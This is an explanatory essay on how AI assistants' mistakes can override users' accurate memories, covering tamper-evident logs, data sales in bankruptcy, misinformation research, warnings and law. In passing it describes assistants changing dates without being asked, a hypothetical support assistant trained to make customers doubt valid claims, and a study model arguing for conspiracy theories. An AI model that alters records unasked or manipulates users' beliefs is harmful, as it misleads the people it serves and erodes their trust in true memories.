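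Many office and cloud storage services keep earlier versions of files. A user can compare a contract with the version from before the assistant edited it, which may settle a question about a payment term within minutes. But the service holds that history and may keep it for a limited time. If the assistant works through the user's account, the history may also list the assistant's edits under the user's name. Users already misremember which work was theirs and which was the AI's, so seeing their own name could easily convince them that they made the change.

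| Existing tool | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat export | What the provider's copy contained on the day of the export | Anyone can edit the file afterwards |
| File version history | What a document contained before an edit | The service holds it, and the listed editor may be wrong |
| Git, a version tool for programmers | The order and content of saved versions, linked by hashes | Someone who controls every copy can rebuild the history |
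| Content Credentials for photos and video | Which device or program made or edited the file, with a signature | Software can remove the credentials |
| The client's email | What the client wrote, often with a signature from their mail service | Covers only what the client put in writing |

The client's email may be the best of these in the deadline case, because the assistant did not write it and the client is the only other person who knows what they agreed. The user should keep a copy outside the mailbox if the assistant can delete messages there. Signed photographs help less often. Most photographs lack credentials, so a missing credential is weak evidence that someone has edited the picture.

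Verifiable chat logs are still mostly proposals, and VCT is a prototype. Its extra computation took at most a few milliseconds per operation, and its security data added only 0.9 percent to the storage needed for a 21-kilobyte conversation. Speed and storage therefore probably don't prevent companies from offering signed transcripts. Companies may instead be reluctant to give users signed evidence of their assistants' mistakes.

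Engineers are also working on common formats. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for signed records of an agent's messages, actions and visible reasoning. A related IETF proposal would attach the files that the agent modified, using the general container for conversations described in *The JSON format for vCon* (Petrie, 2026). Attaching the files would be particularly useful in a contract dispute, because the record would hold the edited document as well as the assistant's account of the edit.

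Both of these formats for agent records were still drafts in the second half of 2026. Birkholz and colleagues wrote theirs largely for organizations that must show that they follow rules, including legal duties to keep logs. Such an organization could meet the standard and still keep every record to itself, so a user also needs the product to provide a signed copy.

### An unchanged entry can still be false

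A log can show that an entry has not changed since 5 February, but not that the client settled on the 14th. If the user misheard the date, the log preserves the mistake. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious participant could insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can secretly hide or alter an entry afterwards.

Such a log can still be good evidence. In the earlier example, the remembered date had a 32 percent chance of being correct when it conflicted with a record that was right 95 percent of the time. Suppose the user has a log entry, written straight after the call, that also gives the date as the 14th, and that such entries are right 97 percent of the time. If errors in the memory, the log and the assistant are independent, the chance that the 14th is correct rises to 94 percent.

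However, a user who misheard the client would probably both write down and remember the wrong date, so treating the log and the memory as independent would again be double counting. If the memory adds nothing to the log, the figure is 63 percent. The true value probably lies between this and the figure that assumes independence, and both favour the 14th. The log helps because the user wrote it while the call was fresh and before the assistant mentioned the 21st.

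The benefit disappears if the assistant writes the log. If an AI recap with the wrong date entered the chain, people might trust it more because the hashes would prove that it was old and unaltered. A log should therefore keep the original messages, or at least a note in the user's own words, and label any AI summary as a summary. The label should stay with the entry if the assistant later copies it to a calendar.

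### Deletion, privacy and lost keys

A log that keeps everything forever would be a liability for many users because it could contain a client's confidential plans or a user's questions about an illness. Birkholz and colleagues note in an earlier version of their draft that records may contain personal data and that organizations must balance keeping records against collecting as little data as possible.

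One solution is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the text in a separate file. The user can then delete the text and its random number. The remaining hash reveals practically nothing, and the chain still works because the hash is still there. But the user can no longer prove what the entry contained, so deleting the note of 5 February would remove both the private information and the evidence about the deadline. It is less clear whether keeping the hash would satisfy a legal right to erasure.

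A dishonest provider could also use deletion to remove inconvenient entries. In VCT, when a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces the conversation's hash with a new one that depends on the old hash and the time of deletion, so the gap stays visible even though the contents are gone. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the log's operator delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it has not deleted any others.

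Signatures create a different privacy problem. VCT requires both the user and the company to sign, which protects the company from users who fabricate or selectively present conversations but also prevents users from later denying what they typed. Xing and colleagues cite the American criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. A user who only wants proof of what the assistant said could do without their own signature, although a company might then object that the user can hide the later conversations.

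Private keys are another weak point. A thief who steals one can sign false entries, but cannot backdate them if the timestamps come from an honest service. Someone who loses the key to an encrypted log may be unable to read it. VCT derives the user's signing key from a secret stored on their devices and a password, but its design does not cover recovering or replacing compromised keys. This may be a serious obstacle for people with memory problems, who have much to gain from a log but may be more likely to forget the password.

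Old evidence also needs maintenance. If researchers found a way to break a hash function, every timestamp that used it would be in doubt. Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old certificates again with a stronger function before the old one fails. The services that hold the hashes can also close. Let's Encrypt, which issues web certificates, planned to shut down its older transparency logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). It had newer logs to replace them, but a user who needs a proof to last ten years should keep the certificates and hashes in more than one place.

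### When the company that holds the records is sold

Character.AI, a service where users had built up long chat histories with chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and sought to sell user data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale.

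On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user information will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts and chat histories without interruption. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

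This may turn out well for adults, since their histories would survive a bankruptcy that could have erased them. But users did not choose who would hold their records next. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported in November that the contract form for bidders left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for the data. The court could still add protections when it approves the sale. In its announcement, the company also did not explain what will happen to younger users' histories, and these users may lose the only copy of their conversations.

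Nothing suggests that anyone plans to alter these histories. The sale matters because a user who relies on a provider's copy to support their memory depends on whoever later owns that copy, which may be a company that did not exist when the conversation took place. Dupré reports that the winning bidder was incorporated on 13 November. A transcript the user had downloaded would survive a change of owner. If the original company had signed it, the user could still prove its origin after that company closed, provided they had also kept a trustworthy copy of the company's public key.

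### Who would check the log

A tamper-evident log provides no protection unless someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach warn that a dishonest operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it undetected. They therefore call for frequent audits and assume that at least one auditor is honest.

With Certificate Transparency, people browsing the web don't have to do the checking themselves. Browsers reject certificates without signed timestamps from trusted logs, according to FreeIPA's *Using Certificate Transparency logs*, and monitoring services search the logs for certificates that look wrong. In a paper on its log software, Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do the most demanding checks, which require downloading all the data.

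A personal log would need similar automation. An app on the user's phone could save the latest hash each day, confirm that the new log extends the old one and report any changed entries. It could also compare the log with the calendar and tell the user, "The assistant changed this deadline from 14 to 21 March on Tuesday." The user would then know what changed and who changed it, and would have less reason to assume they typed the wrong date. The experiments by Pereira and colleagues suggest that an alert this specific can help without making people distrust genuine entries.

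An assistant may make dozens of legitimate edits in a day, and a user who gets an alert for each one will probably start to ignore the alerts. A fault in the app could also make sound records look suspect. The app might therefore alert the user only when the assistant changes a date, an amount or a name without being asked, and record other edits in the log without an alert.

Users may not check even a well-designed log, because asking the assistant is easier. Xing and colleagues measured their system's speed and storage use, but not whether people would consult a log or believe it over a confident answer from the assistant. A log could prevent the kind of self-blame that Stille and colleagues observed, but only if the user thinks to check it.

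## Other ways to protect accurate memories

A user who keeps no log can still write down what they remember before asking the assistant. Warnings, clearer displays, later corrections and legal rights may also help. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people who remembered correctly when their assistant was wrong. Much of the evidence therefore comes from witnesses to staged crimes.

### Writing it down before asking

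Psychologists designed the Self-Administered Interview for cases where police cannot question every witness soon after a crime. Witnesses work alone through a booklet with instructions to picture the scene, report everything without guessing, describe the people involved and sketch the layout.

In *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*, Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012) showed people a simulated crime and had half of them complete a self-administered interview booklet straight away. After a delay, everyone encountered false details, in a news report in one study and in misleading questions in the other. People who had completed the booklet forgot less and were significantly more resistant to the false details.

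Later tests were less encouraging. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, showed 141 students a video of a burglary. Some then completed the interview, some wrote a free account and some did neither. One to two weeks later, they all read a news article that got eight details wrong, such as the make of the burglars' car. Neither kind of early account made students less likely to choose the false details in a test. In a companion experiment without misinformation, an early account reduced wrong answers from 32 percent to 22 or 23 percent.

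Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, ran a similar experiment with 93 students. A week after the video, students who had given an early account recalled about 69 correct details, compared with 51 for those who had not. They also repeated fewer of the eight false details, an average of 0.57 compared with 0.90. That difference was not significant, but the experiment was small and could have missed a real reduction of this size. An early account therefore seems to preserve detail, but it is uncertain whether it protects against misinformation.

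In these last two experiments, the students took the final test without their earlier accounts in front of them. But a user can reread a note, so it can settle a dispute even if writing it did nothing to strengthen the memory. This is why the first draft of Liu's email to the teacher was useful evidence. The user has to write the note before the assistant answers, or they may copy the assistant's mistake into it.

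A note also preserves the user's own mistakes. In the experiment by Gomes and colleagues, students repeated 55 percent of their early errors a week later. The interview took them 18 minutes aloud and 30 minutes typed, which is too long to do after every phone call. One line is more realistic, such as "5 February: client first proposed the 21st, settled on 14 March." Including the rejected date helps explain where the assistant's version may have come from.

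### Warning people about false information

*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) pooled 25 papers in which researchers warned people after exposing them to misinformation and just before testing their memory. The table shows the average share of correct answers about the original event in the studies that directly compared people who were warned with people who were not.

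| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Details that the misinformation had targeted | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Other details | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Gap | 23.2 points | 8.1 points |

The warning removed about two thirds of the gap. Blank and Launay also report that warnings reduced the effect to 43 percent of its original size, which they calculate by dividing an odds ratio of 1.47 by one of 3.40. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret, because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect.

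Most of the improvement came from better memory for the targeted details. Accuracy on other details fell by 3.3 points, which was not a statistically significant drop. If it is real, it matters for assistants, because most of what a user checks will not have been the target of an error. Let q be the share of remembered details that the assistant has contradicted with false information. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is then

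11.8q − 3.3(1 − q)

A general warning would improve accuracy only if the assistant had wrongly contradicted more than about 22 percent of the details. If it had wrongly contradicted 5 percent, the warning would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points. These estimates assume that the warning makes people less accurate about the other details. If that drop is really zero, the warning would never do harm. The studies cannot rule out either possibility, but they give a reason to save warnings for cases where an error is likely, such as when the assistant finds two dates for the same deadline.

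The wording of a warning may matter too. In three of the papers, researchers warned that they had included false information and explained why. No significant misinformation effect remained after these explanations, though their advantage over other warnings was only marginally significant in a more cautious analysis. An assistant could give a similar explanation, such as "I may have taken the 21st from the client's first proposal." Discrediting the source, for example by calling it biased, made no measurable difference on average.

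Blank and Launay excluded warnings given before the misinformation, so their averages do not apply to a notice at the top of a chat. An early warning could work differently, because people can examine the information more carefully as they read it. In a 1982 experiment they describe, warning people that a police report's author was inexperienced helped only if they were told before reading the report. But a general notice may not be enough. In the crash-video study, telling people that an AI system had written the summary did not protect them.

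### Showing the source before the claim

AI text can also influence people who say they value it less than other sources. In September 2026, Wang, Goyal and colleagues reported in *First Impressions* an experiment in which 278 people judged four products sold on Amazon. Participants read a product description, then customer reviews and an AI summary in either order. The researchers edited the summaries so that some praised a product's features and others criticised them.

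The summary moved people's ratings towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Yet in about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5 percent. Ranking a summary as less helpful isn't quite the same as distrusting it, and whatever people read first has more room to change their opinion. Still, the result suggests that scepticism doesn't reliably stop an assistant from influencing a user, and that reading the original first may help.

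In the deadline case, the assistant could show the user's message of 5 February, with its date, above its own answer. The user would then read "settled on 14 March" before seeing any claim about the 21st. This works only if the memory system kept the message, and some systems discard the source when they write a memory entry. If the assistant cites the calendar, it should also show who created the calendar entry and what information they used.

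Designers could also have the assistant label its guesses, ask before changing a record, and show every change. None of the research described here tested these measures in a dispute between a user and an assistant, but some experiments come close.

| Measure | Closest evidence | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Show the original passage and date | Reading reviews first weakened the influence of an AI summary | That seeing the passage protects an accurate personal memory |
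| Mark inference as inference | Labelling a whole summary as AI-written did not help | Whether a label on one doubtful claim works better |
| Ask before changing a record | Witnesses caught most changes to their statements within two days | Whether users still read the request after approving dozens of others |
| Show every change | A specific alert helped people find a false entry in a list | Whether alerts still help after months of use |

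Asking before making a change lets the user check it early. Witnesses missed far more changes after a month, so a user is more likely to catch a wrong date when the assistant proposes it than when the deadline arrives. The request should show both values, as in "Change 14 March to 21 March?", because "Update your calendar?" gives the user nothing to compare with their memory. Asking also carries a risk, because a user who approves a wrong date without reading it creates a record that they agreed to it.

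Researchers have also tested instructing the model to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale without such an instruction and by 4.6 points when researchers told it to use only accurate claims. The instruction did not significantly weaken the model's arguments against the theories.

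The remaining 4.6 points show that a model can mislead people with claims that are mostly true. "The client proposed 21 March" is true but could make the user doubt their memory of the 14th. The instruction also relies on the model recognising which claims are false, which is harder for a private deadline than for a well-known conspiracy theory.

### Correcting the error afterwards

Some errors will get past all these measures. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can give up a false memory once they learn the truth. They told 123 adults an invented story, that the participant had been lost in a shopping centre at age five, along with three true events supplied by a relative. By the end of the second interview, 14 percent said they remembered being lost, and another 52 percent believed it had happened but did not remember it.

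The interviewer then revealed which event was false, explained why the researchers had invented it and described how memory can become distorted. The table shows what participants reported before and after this debriefing. The last column covers the 101 people who answered a later survey.

| | Before debriefing | Immediately after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered being lost | 14% | 11% | 6% |
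| Believed it happened | 52%, not counting those who remembered it | 7% | 8% |

Participants' belief in the event fell almost immediately, but their memories of it faded more slowly. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event immediately after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it had happened. Richer memories were harder to remove. Some participants may also have been remembering a real event, since children do get lost and parents forget, and two described a different occasion from the one in the invented story.

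Costello and colleagues found that people could also recover from false claims made by an AI model. In their first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory and raised belief by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

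These results are encouraging for people who have accepted something false, but they do not show that correction restores trust in true memories. Greene and colleagues report participants' belief and memory after the debriefing only for the false event, not for the three true ones. Costello and colleagues studied mostly false theories, so a lower final belief was usually an improvement. The user with the deadline instead needs a correction that raises their belief in the 14th after the assistant has lowered it.

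Correction might also do harm, because a debriefing that teaches people how easily memory goes wrong could make them trust their true memories less. This may have happened in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. Researchers should measure this effect.

Under the erosion model, correcting a date may not be enough to restore a user's trust in their own memory. Suppose ten contradictions lowered that trust to 18/30, or 0.6, and a log later shows that the assistant caused eight of them. Trust rises to 18/22, or 0.82, if the user stops counting those eight as mistakes, and to 26/30, or 0.87, if the user counts them as times their memory was right. Saying "The deadline is 14 March" corrects only the date, while saying "You were right about 14 March, and my entry was wrong" also gives the user a reason to trust their memory again.

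*Reducing interrogative suggestibility* examines self-affirmation and positive feedback as more direct ways to support witnesses. It notes that people may give in to a suggestion when they are unsure of a correct memory. The user who doubts 14 March has the same problem. But encouragement that ignores accuracy could strengthen a false memory, so an assistant should tell the user they were right only when an independent record shows it.

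### What the law requires in December 2026

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques also cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability could protect someone with dementia.

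An assistant that gives a wrong date by mistake would probably not break either rule. The case would be stronger against a company that trained a support assistant to make customers doubt valid claims, but a customer who lost a small refund might struggle to show significant harm.

The Act's record-keeping duties would help the user even less. They require high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring, to record events automatically. A general assistant that manages a calendar would not normally count. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Even where the duties apply, they mainly support oversight of the system, and the companies keep the logs.

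The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, is more useful. It lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data and have inaccurate data corrected. They can also ask the company to restrict its use of a disputed item while it checks that item. A copy might include the message of 5 February in which the user gave the date as the 14th. But the company normally has a month to respond, so the answer to a request made on 7 March could arrive after the deadline.

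The user should ask for the copy before asking for the correction, because overwriting "21 March" will fix the calendar but may erase the evidence that the assistant made the mistake. The right to correction does not oblige the company to accept the user's memory as proof. If the company deleted the original message and the client never put the date in writing, the user may have little evidence for the claim.

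Since January 2026, a California law, SB 524, has required police agencies that use AI to write reports to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and of any video or audio it drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true.

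The first draft lets a defendant see whether a disputed detail came from the AI and whether the officer changed it. It cannot show what the officer remembered before reading it, and an officer whose memory had shifted to match the draft could sign the report in good faith. Requiring officers to write a short account before they read the draft would preserve a record of what they remembered. The law does not cover a private user's calendar.

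None of these laws specifically requires a consumer assistant to tell users when it has changed their records.

### What distrust would cost people who need reminders

Teaching people to distrust assistants could also make them ignore correct reminders. How much this would hurt them depends on how good their memory is. The table compares people who always follow their own memory with people who always follow the assistant, assuming each question has two possible answers.

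| Memory right | Assistant right | Correct answers in 100 from memory | Correct answers in 100 from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 95 |
| 60% | 95% | 60 | 95 |
| 90% | 75% | 90 | 75 |
| 60% | 75% | 60 | 75 |

The person with the stronger memory gets five fewer answers right by refusing the better assistant's help, and the person with the weaker memory gets 35 fewer. Even the poor assistant is more reliable than the weaker memory. Someone who misses a dose of medicine because they distrusted a correct reminder could suffer far more than someone who delivers work late.

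AI memory aids could be beneficial. IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post article, describes two systems, Memoro and MemPal, from MIT researcher Pattie Maes and her team. The systems record parts of a person's day so that the person can later ask what someone said or where they left their keys. Early tests with older people were promising. Maes had been thinking about her mother, who wrote herself reminders, such as that her daughter would visit in two weeks. Her mother is now 96, and her memory has declined too far for the technology to help her.

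The objection is strong against general advice to distrust assistants, but much weaker against showing a source, because a source can make a correct reminder more convincing. If an assistant says "Your daughter said on Monday that she will visit on the 14th" and includes a recording of her saying it, the person doesn't have to doubt either the assistant or themselves.

A wrong entry can also do the most harm to people with poor memory. Like Otto with his notebook, they may have no memory that conflicts with it. They may also be less able to use the safeguards, since a request to approve a change does little for someone who has forgotten the original appointment. None of the experiments on warnings or early accounts described here focused on people with memory impairment. The papers that Blank and Launay pooled tested students and children, so the small harm to accurate memories they found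 could be larger or smaller in people with memory impairment.

A relative or carer could also receive alerts about important records, such as those of medicines and medical appointments, and check the records against the prescription or the clinic's letter. This would reduce the burden on the person with the impairment but give someone else influence over what that person believes about their own life. The log should therefore show the relative's or carer's edits alongside the assistant's.
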